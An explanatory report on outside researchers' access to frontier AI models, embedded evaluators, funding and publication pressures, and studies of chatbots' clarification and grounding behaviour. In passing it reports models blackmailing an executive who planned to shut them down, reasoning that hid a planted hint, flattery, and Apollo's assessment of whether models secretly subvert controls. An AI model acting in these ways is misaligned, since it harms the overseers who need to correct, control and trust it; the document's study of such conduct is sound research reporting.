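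Anthropic now has two routes to reduced safeguards, one for security teams and one for life scientists. It lists none for alignment researchers, though some control teams might qualify as security teams. On a test of scientific work with tools, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference the company attributes to the safeguards. So the safeguards seldom interfere with ordinary science, but the test doesn't cover studies that deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Safeguards have probably become a larger part of the gap for alignment researchers than the author expected.

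The **cost** of using Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. At those rates, the test of 500 agent tasks priced earlier at $5,000 would cost between $4,000 and $20,000, depending on how much of the text the model writes. The post suggests that philanthropists could pay such bills for outside groups. They may do so for well-known safety nonprofits but are less likely to for a doctoral student, and most academics in the Brown University survey had no budget for cloud computing.

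The author put tuning methods last, assuming that a developer's general improvements would carry over to outsiders' tasks. That is plausible for someone who wants help writing code, but a commenter pointed out that it doesn't hold for someone whose experiment consists of training the model.

### Using a model and studying it

The same commenter distinguished using AI to speed up research from studying the AI itself, and considered access for the two about equally important. Studying a model requires fine-tuning it, seeing its internals, or writing the beginning of its reply to see how it continues, none of which a faster or cheaper chatbot makes possible.

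OpenAI's largest academic programme lets researchers use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced on 16 November 2026 that the programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, would expand to as many as 200,000 people. OpenAI is awarding 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each grant gives ChatGPT Plus to one researcher and up to two collaborators. In the summer, OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, for a first group of 10,000 and chose by lottery, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026).

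Indian researchers can apply for 12 free months of ChatGPT Plus if they are faculty members or postdoctoral researchers in science, mathematics or engineering and have a qualifying paper from the last three years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* (2026). In a survey of 251 participants in the pilot, respondents estimated that their work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. They had applied for the product, so they probably overestimated the time saved, but even a much smaller saving would be worth having.

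An alignment researcher could use the grant to write code or search the literature. It would be less useful for running a large experiment on the model, because the new grants consist of chat subscriptions and the July programme, according to The New Indian Express's *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*, excluded API credits.

All three leading companies have had smaller programmes to support research. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits for work on the responsible use of AI and its risks. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits for projects on safety and alignment. Google offered academic staff and doctoral students credits and higher usage limits for its Gemini models. At Mythos 5.2's price, $1,000 would buy 25 million tokens of output, or 1,250 long reasoned answers of 20,000 tokens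 each. That is enough to compare a few prompts carefully, but not to test agents at any significant scale.

Academics with ordinary API access can normally publish without the company's approval, but they remain bound by its usage rules. Credits pay for more requests to the same interface and don't change the level of access. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million to outside science through 2027, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to provide free ChatGPT access to researchers*. This includes $50 million for NextGenAI, a partnership with universities and other institutions. Most of what the company describes there concerns using AI for discoveries in other fields.

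Informal arrangements used to fill some of the gap. Commenters on the forum post recalled that OpenAI gave outsiders GPT-4's base model, from before its post-training, fairly freely around 2023, but that "helpful-only" models were much harder to get. Developers train these models to follow instructions but don't train them to refuse harmful ones. Helpful-only models are valuable for alignment research because they show what refusal training changes, but they are also the models a developer would least like to lose control of.

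### Reasons for restricting access

Anthropic argues for limiting access to Mythos 5.2 because the skills that help defenders and biologists could also help people mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Someone who steals a password could misuse the model through a university account. Vetting reduces the risk but requires staff.

Deeper access also carries risks. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. Unedited reasoning text is good training material for a competitor, and OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage when it decided to hide the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. Even token probabilities can reveal confidential details of a model. Also in 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that they could recover part of a commercial model's final layer through its API, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

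As with chat logs, these reasons count more against general release than against supervised research. They are also weak reasons for withholding checkpoints of models that were surpassed long ago. A developer also has a commercial interest in calling something a security matter, and outsiders can't easily tell commercial motives from security ones. The forum commenter who asked for fine-tuning access expected the technical obstacles to shrink, because growing companies will need systems that stay safe even if an employee is untrustworthy, and the same systems would make it easier to let outsiders in.

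### Auditing a closed model from outside

Researchers can still learn a good deal about a model with only API access. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) look for behaviour that a company may have trained into its model to serve its own interests, such as evasive answers about politics or its owner. Many questions on these subjects have no agreed correct answer, so they measure how far one model's replies differ from those of other companies' models.

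They put the same questions to every model and use a separate program to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For one question, the deviation of the target model T among K models is

d = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(e_T, e_k))

where e_T is the embedding of the target's reply, e_k is that of another model's reply, and the sum covers all the other models. The cosine is close to 1 when two replies mean much the same. If the target's distances from three other models are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.32, then d is 0.32. The team averages d over all the questions and tests whether the result is significantly higher than the same average for the other models.

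As a second check, a language model scores each reply on a seven-point scale for evasion, refusal and slanted framing. If the target gets 6 and the median of the others is 2, its deviation on that question is 4. The two methods can make different mistakes, so a finding is more convincing when they agree.

The main case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that journalists had accused of avoiding subjects sensitive in China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum put 100 questions on such subjects to eight systems, including two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one on DeepSeek's own service and one on Amazon's. Comparing the copies is useful because evasion that appears only in the first probably comes from something DeepSeek's service adds, while evasion in both suggests that it comes from the model's training. But the statistical tests assume that the models are independent, and two copies of one model are not. If the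 evasion comes from training, including the second copy also makes the first look less unusual than it is.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum claim to show only relative deviation between models. Their method can't show that a company intended the difference, and it can't detect a fault that all the models share, such as flattery. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that models from both companies had some trouble with flattery when the companies tested each other's released models in 2025, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. A comparison between companies could also miss a shared shortage of clarifying questions.

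Outside tests are also a poor way to prove that a behaviour is absent. If 100 replies contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit applies only to questions like the ones asked. An auditor cannot learn from replies alone which training data caused a problem, or what the model does when the company's own staff use it.

### Embedded evaluators

The companies have begun to let a few outsiders look for this missing evidence. Earlier evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release, though OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given some of them early checkpoints of o3. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

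In October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a limited task and needs approval to publish.

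Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The company also bars evaluators from owning its shares. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. One weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who examines them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

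OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see some of the checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
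|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
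| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 18 November 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the tasks were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said the company was quietly abandoning the September promise.

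OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Under Apollo's terms, for example, Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

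The rule has a sensible purpose, since one employee may be mistaken, but it also makes it harder for staff to reveal a problem the company would prefer to leave out. Korbak has a personal stake in the dispute, but the published terms support his main point. An employee would have access to Slack and could talk to colleagues without telling management first. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

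Even so, the pilot gives Apollo evidence that no outside test could. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. An auditor with only API access could examine just the second claim, and only for released models. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires records of how OpenAI's staff use the models.

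Neither company has a university among its evaluators. The evaluators' work deals far more with deception, sabotage and weapons than with everyday misunderstandings, and Anthropic doesn't share customer data with METR, so METR's team can't study how real users correct the assistant. A university group that wants to know when a commercial model became less likely to ask questions still has to infer this from the versions the company has sold.

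## Researchers, funding and decisions to publish

Academics can most reliably see a frontier model's training records by taking a job at the company that keeps them. Most people with new doctorates in AI go into industry, although the share has fallen since 2022. Their employers can decide what they publish, while funders of research outside the companies have some influence over what it covers.

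### Where researchers go

In 2011 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada divided almost evenly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts 40.9% in industry and 41.6% in academia. By 2022 the split was 70.7% to 20.0%, according to HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024). The latest figures from Stanford HAI, for 2024, are 62.75% and 31.59%. (It also gives an industry share of 65%, down from 77% in 2022, but those percentages leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.)

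Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities, but the numbers of people are small. Companies hired 280 of these graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while university hires rose from 79 to 145. Universities gained from a larger supply of graduates. The academic figure probably includes postdocs, who may join a company a year or two later.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47%, while the share at six large technology firms rose from 5% to 11%.

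The team then tested whether publishing a paper makes such a job more likely, using data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes rejected submissions and their reviews public. Among some 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, the team compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar reviews and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance helped men get jobs at the big firms and women get tenure-track posts. The results suggest that companies use academic peer review to pick researchers early, but they provide little evidence about alignment jobs in particular, because the six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

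Established academics also leave for industry. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay. Industry employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of academics who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 it reached 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who moved stayed in industry over the following five years.

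More recent signs of strain are harder to interpret. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, departments that respond regularly had 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors in 2025 than a year earlier. Nine in ten departments lost at least one faculty member. Some of them retired or changed university, so the losses don't measure a flow to companies. New enrolments in computer science doctorates also fell by 15%, so companies and universities will have fewer graduates to hire in the early 2030s.

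### What the jobs pay

The academic salaries below are medians from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. The figure for new PhDs is an average that US employers projected in a survey, reported in Ngo's *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

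| Position in the United States | Salary |
|---|---|
| Postdoc in computing, 2025 | $66,504 for nine months |
| Assistant professor of computing, 2025 | $131,032 for nine months |
| Full professor of computing, 2025 | $203,943 for nine months |
| New computer science PhD, 2026 | $121,667 a year |
| Alignment researcher at Anthropic, 2026 | $350,000 to $500,000 a year |

An assistant professor whose grants paid their usual monthly salary all summer would make about $175,000 a year. Anthropic's salary range starts at twice that, and an earlier Anthropic advertisement for a similar role also offered equity. But the average employer pays far less. The projected salary for new PhDs has fallen two years in a row and is lower than an assistant professor's.

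The Census records show the same concentration at the top. Between 2011 and 2021, men doing AI research earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. For the best-paid 1%, the 2021 figures were $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, a gap about five times as large as twenty years earlier. All amounts are in 2015 dollars. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and don't include unexercised stock options. The gap for the most sought-after people is probably wider now.

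Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) argues that leading researchers move to companies to get enough compute for their experiments, as well as for higher pay. Universities are therefore short of staff partly because they are short of chips. Companies also compete to hire the engineers a university would need to run a large cluster.

### Joint posts, internships and fellowships

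Some researchers work for both a university and a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. Second jobs in industry provided 7.6% of their total earnings, up from 6.3%. Both figures are too low because the records leave out most consulting. A joint post keeps a professor available to teach and supervise, and it often helps students find internships. But the professor's university group normally can't use the company's models or logs, and interns usually lose their access when they leave.

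Fellowships have become a common way into alignment research, particularly for people without a doctorate in the subject. For its 2026 groups, Anthropic advertised a four-month fellowship paying $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. A fellow receives about as much in four months as the median postdoc does in nine, and the compute budget would cover renting eight H100s for the whole period at the price assumed earlier. Fellows have mentors but not the access that employees have, and they mostly work with open-weight models and public APIs. Anthropic expects them to produce something public, such as a paper. It has said that more than 80% of its first group produced papers and that more than 40% later joined the company full-time, which makes the programme an effective way to recruit as well.

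The mentoring programme MATS depends largely on philanthropy and reports that about four in five of its alumni work in AI safety. Neither programme has published a comparison with similar applicants it rejected, like the one Miserocchi and colleagues made for ICLR, so nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

### Who pays for outside research

Governments, philanthropists and AI companies all fund alignment research outside the companies, often through the same scheme. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time for some projects. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen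 about 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the selection.

The largest of these grants, about $1.3 million, would pay three alignment researchers at Anthropic for a year, not counting equity. At a university it could support several doctoral students and a postdoc for three years, though a good part of it would go to overheads.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In early 2025 it invited proposals on 21 topics in technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Academics, nonprofits and individuals could all apply, for anything from API credits to the costs of starting an organisation. Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 safety projects in 2025.

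The US government has spent modestly on alignment research. The National Science Foundation's main programme in 2023 was worth $20 million, and Open Philanthropy supplied part of that. AI research in general gets far more. Chesterman and Loy cite $1.5 billion in federal funding for non-defence academic AI research in 2021, but add that Google spent the same amount that year on DeepMind alone.

Companies also make grants directly. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on aligning models more capable than people, and five months later it disbanded the team behind the programme. In late 2025 it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. Such grants can be useful, but universities can't rely on them to fund permanent posts.

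The philanthropic money is partly tied to the industry. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's budget, co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder can also attach conditions that readers don't know about. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced the o3 model, which had scored well on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was paying. Nobody showed that the score was wrong, but readers had thought the test was independent of OpenAI.

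### What companies withhold and what they publish

At most companies, staff need permission to publish. Reviewers check a draft for trade secrets, security risks and possible patents, and sometimes for its effect on the company's reputation. Academics usually need no such approval, except for work under a contract with a company.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its process for approving papers stricter. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They also said the company had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with GPT-4. They said it had stopped another paper, which revealed a weakness in ChatGPT, because it might have looked like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security weaknesses. In December 2025,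 *WIRED* reported that, according to its sources, OpenAI had become reluctant to release economic research on the harm AI might do to jobs, and at least two staff members had left as a result. OpenAI disputed this account and said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

Most decisions to withhold or limit publication leave no public record, so it is hard to say how common they are. However, the limits on publication in OpenAI's agreements with its outside assessors are known.

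Studies of careers show how much researchers' publishing falls after they move to industry, whatever the reason. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities, so that everyone had changed jobs. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the others and receiving more than six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six large firms with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, the first group's output had fallen relative to the second by about 46% for AI papers and about 65% for papers in the rest of computer science. They roughly estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. That estimate could be too high if researchers rushed out papers to get hired. The group that joined the firms also produced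 more highly cited AI papers after the move, so the loss in quality is smaller than the loss in number.

Neither study can distinguish papers that a company blocked from papers nobody wrote because the job was to build a product, and neither looks at alignment separately. The second limitation matters because companies publish a great deal of alignment research, some of it unflattering. In June 2025 Anthropic described a simulated office in which models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did so at similar or somewhat lower rates. The same year, Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint to answer a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Meta's two papers on training with user feedback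 also include the versions that went wrong.

### The argument about funding bias

The case that company money distorts alignment research has roughly this structure:

1. Companies employ many of the people who do the research, and supply money, models or compute to many of the others.
2. Companies benefit more from some questions and answers than from others.
3. The people who choose projects, award grants and approve papers respond to those interests, perhaps without noticing.
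4. No other funder is large enough to make up for what this leaves out.

If all four are true, published research as a whole will lean towards what is useful to companies, even if every paper is honest.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. Chesterman and Loy argue that companies will nearly always choose a project with a clear business case over one on, say, a language with little digital text. The sums from other funders described above are small next to what companies spend, but a few million pounds pays for a lot of research on a question that needs no frontier model.

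The disputed step is whether researchers and managers respond to company interests, and here influence on topics needs separating from influence on findings.

Chesterman and Loy cite a 2025 study by Strauss and colleagues, which found that corporate safety research concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Akcigit and colleagues had suggested that commercial incentives might lead companies to neglect alignment itself. Strauss and colleagues instead describe companies that do study alignment, but mainly the parts that help them prepare a model for release. Research on whether an assistant misunderstands its users belongs mostly to the category that gets less attention. The focus on work before release doesn't have to come from a wish to avoid awkward questions. Companies have unreleased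 models and universities don't, so one would expect companies to do more work on them even if nobody's motives were commercial.

There is much less evidence on whether funding affects findings. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review pooled comparisons of drug and device studies and found that those with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. It could do this because many studies with different sponsors had asked similar questions about the same treatments. Alignment has no comparable body of work, only individual cases, such as the two papers that DeepMind reportedly stopped. In 2020 Reuters also obtained internal Google correspondence in which a senior manager told researchers to take care to strike a positive tone in a paper on recommendation systems. These cases show managers suppressing or softening results, but they don't show that published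 results are false.

Defenders of company research can answer that much of it provides the only evidence available. Nobody outside OpenAI could have traced the GPT-4o flattery problem to a change in training, and much of the outside work wouldn't exist without company money. Companies have also published results that embarrassed them. Outsiders can test many company claims on released or open-weight models, so a university with a few chips might well find out if a company exaggerated how well a method worked.

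This reply is strong for published findings, such as a blackmail experiment that outsiders can repeat. It is weaker against selective publication, because outsiders can't repeat experiments they don't know about. Alarming results can also serve a company's interests by making its models look powerful and its staff look responsible. On present evidence, it is reasonable to trust a company's published experiment about as much as a university's if others can repeat it, and to be more careful about conclusions drawn from what companies haven't reported. The Alignment Project deals with part of the problem because companies contribute to it but a public body selects the projects, and the donors don't approve the papers.

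Chesterman and Loy describe how the demand to publish at universities, reinforced by rankings, rewards quantity over quality. The ICLR results show how much a single acceptance can be worth to a student, which gives students a reason to choose projects that will produce a clear positive result before the next deadline. A careful replication, or a method that turned out not to work, is worth much less on the job market. Governments can also use research money to pressure universities, which Chesterman and Loy say has happened recently in the United States.

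Short grants particularly hinder research on conversational grounding. To see whether people correct an assistant less as they get used to it, a university would have to keep the service running and its users interested for several years, through changes of model and staff. Most grants last two or three years, and the doctoral student who built the service will probably leave around the time the grant ends.

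## Grounding research with and without company logs

Researchers have studied conversational grounding using old conversations between people, public chat logs, paid participants and simulated users. A few university students have also analysed Microsoft's private logs as interns. Those logs have added less than one might expect because the resulting studies used little beyond the text of the conversations.

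### Replaying human conversations

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, the 2023 Stanford study by Shaikh and colleagues, used 100 conversations from each of three existing collections: emotional support chats, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. One participant in each conversation had an expert role, such as the teacher. For each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the turn, so the model and the human expert always responded to the same history.

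GPT-4 labelled the turns that contained a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see". On average, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than the human experts to use these.

Results varied widely around the average. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of turns, about as often as the teachers (12.0%). In emotional support, it did so in 10.8% of turns, compared with 27.9% for human supporters. It never asked for clarification in the support chats, but the human supporters did so in only 3% of their turns.

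A model could also ask often enough but at the wrong moments. To check this, the team used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two parties agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. When the team instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, its follow-ups in the support chats rose to 42% of turns, well above the human rate. At those rates, the model and a supporter would agree on about 54% of turns by chance. The measured κ of 0.26 means they agreed on about 66%. κ was 0.12 without the instruction and 0.36 between two people. The instruction therefore improved the timing of follow-ups as well as increasing their number, though the model now asked too many. It did not help with clarifications, where agreement fell slightly below chance.

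The same study provides evidence that preference training makes the problem worse. The team trained Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, first on demonstrations and then on UltraFeedback's preference pairs, and saved ten checkpoints at each stage. Training on demonstrations had no clear effect on agreement with the human supporters, but agreement fell steadily during preference training. A likely reason is that 13.8% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The result is more reliable for follow-ups than for clarifications, which made up less than 1% of the model's turns both before and after preference training.

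No user replied to the turns GPT-3.5 wrote. Skipping a clarifying question did no harm if the model correctly guessed what someone meant, but the method can't distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. Shaikh and colleagues also note that their data came from crowd workers, not from people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Grounding in real chatbot conversations

The later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, uses conversations in which people did reply to a model. Shaikh and colleagues analysed 55,344 English conversations from WildChat and 13,100 from Bing Chat while Shaikh was an intern at Microsoft. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a public collection in which one crowd worker plays the assistant and another the customer.

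They sorted turns by their role in mutual understanding. Acts such as follow-ups and acknowledgements move the conversation on. Clarifications and overresponses deal with doubt about what somebody meant. Repairs, reformulations and restarts deal with a failure that has already happened.

| Act | Example | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | "Can you make it longer?" | Users make 15.6 times as many as the assistant | Users make 1.7 times as many |
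| Clarification | "Do you want a story or a plan for one?" | 2% of assistant turns, 6% of user turns | 2% of assistant turns, 3% of user turns |
| Overresponse | The user wants a story and gets a writing guide as well | 45% of assistant turns | 5% of assistant turns |
| Repair | "I meant JavaScript, not Python" | 18% of user turns | 3% of user turns |
| Reformulation | The user makes the same request in other words | 5% of user turns | 4% of user turns |
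| Restart | The user leaves and soon tries the same request again | 10.7% of sessions, in WildChat only | Not measured |

The chatbots clarified as rarely as the human assistants in MultiWOZ, so their low rate doesn't by itself show that they clarify too little. The better evidence is that chatbot users had to correct the assistant six times as often as MultiWOZ's customers did. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since booking a hotel leaves less room for misunderstanding than writing a cover letter. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the collections are hard to compare directly.

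GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. To check them, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After discussing their differences and labelling again, they reached a κ of 0.71. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 score, which falls when a model misses cases or adds false ones, was 0.75 out of 1. Its score for clarifications was 0.67, but the sample contained only seven of them. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled one turn in a hundred as a clarification, half of the chatbots' 2% clarification rate would be spurious. The figures for repairs and overresponses are much too large for an error of that size to matter.

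Failures also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns dealt with a failure, but after one such turn, the chance that the next also did was 30%. In Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%. Perhaps a bad answer confuses the rest of the conversation, but difficult requests would produce the same pattern without one failure causing another. Only an experiment could separate the two explanations.

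The team used the Bing Chat logs mainly to check that WildChat's results were not peculiar to WildChat's users. Microsoft could probably have linked each user's sessions, but the logs the team analysed had no user identifiers, so the team could study restarts only in WildChat, the public collection. The team also couldn't see the hidden instructions that Microsoft gave the model, so it couldn't tell whether one of the model's habits came from those instructions or from OpenAI's training.

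### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built Rifts, a test that other groups could use. They first trained a forecaster, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict from a user's message alone what kind of grounding act the user's next message would contain. This is hard because the forecaster isn't given the assistant's answer. Given one message that led to a certain kind of act and another that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the training ran on a single H100.

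The test consists of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat for which the forecaster was confident and right. A model passes if its first reply contains a follow-up where the user went on to build on the answer, a clarification where the user ran into trouble or doubt, and neither where neither was needed. "What causes tailbone pain?" calls for clarification because the answer depends on the person's age and recent falls. Many people would still want a general answer first, so some of the pass marks are debatable.

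The seven models tested averaged 23%. A model that never asked a question would score 24%, because 24% of the requests in the final test set need no question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 27%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 25%. When a question was needed, the models asked the right kind only about 2% of the time. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer assistants may score differently.

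As a remedy, the team used a forecaster to decide when to add an instruction telling the model to ask for clarification or follow up. With this, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 54%, twice the score of the best unaided model. This result probably overstates how well the method works. The team used one forecaster to choose the test requests and another to decide when to add the instruction, but it trained both in the same way on the same kind of data, so they are likely to share mistakes. The score also measures only whether the model asked something, and nobody checked whether the question was good or whether users would have welcomed it.

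In their review of benchmarks, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave Rifts full marks for testing clarification and repair. The mark for repair seems generous, because Rifts scores only a model's first reply, before there is anything to repair. Other groups can still run and criticise the test because every request in it comes from a public collection, whereas a benchmark made from Bing Chat logs would have stayed inside Microsoft.

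### Chat logs from Ubuntu and Copilot

Researchers don't need a chatbot to learn how misunderstandings affect a task. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 conversations from the public Ubuntu chat logs, in which one person helps another with a computer problem. It looks for "friction", a disruption that arises because two people hold different beliefs about what they share. In one case, a helper assumes the other person knows the command for changing folders, and finds out five turns later that they don't.

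The team, mostly at the University of Maryland, paid three computer science undergraduates $18 an hour to mark friction and judge whether the pair had solved the problem. The work took more than 80 hours, so it cost at least $1,440. One long reinforcement-learning experiment with repeated runs costs more. Anyone can check the labels against the original chats.

Friction appeared in 53% of the conversations that solved the problem and 64% of those that did not. Sarkar and colleagues describe the link between friction and success as significant, but a difference that large between groups of 60 and 140 conversations would appear by chance about one time in seven. By the rule of thumb given earlier for A/B tests, detecting it reliably would take about 320 conversations in each group. Annotating that many at the same rate of pay would cost roughly $4,600, which a university can afford.

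A larger budget wouldn't remove the disagreement between annotators. When the team counted any shared turn as a match, pairs of annotators scored between 44 and 66 out of 100 (F1) on finding the same friction. When the team also scored how closely the marked passages overlapped, the scores fell to between 14 and 26. GPT-4o scored 51 on the looser measure, within the range of the human pairs, but it was better at noticing friction when somebody openly asked for an explanation. The chats also don't show what people did outside the conversation, where somebody might have solved the problem by searching the web while the helper was still typing.

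Rachel Rudinger of the University of Maryland worked on both this study and one that used private logs, *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025). The second study examined whether Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, pitches its answers at the right level. Palta did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. The team started with 677,801 conversations from June 2024 and selected 25,033 on subjects where expertise matters. The team then used GPT-4 Turbo to rate the user and the assistant on a five-step scale from novice to expert.

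It rated 64% of users as novices and 77% of the assistant's answers as proficient or expert. Users were less satisfied when they knew more than the answer showed, particularly for complex tasks, where the correlation between satisfaction and the gap in expertise was −0.29. For simple tasks, the correlation was close to zero. Users wrote more when the answer matched their level, although even novices seemed more satisfied with expert answers.

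These findings rely on a language model's estimates of user satisfaction from the text of the conversation, not on users' own reports. The model might mistake an expert's blunt writing for dissatisfaction. Palta and colleagues also point out that their results are correlations and can't show that a mismatch in expertise caused the dissatisfaction.

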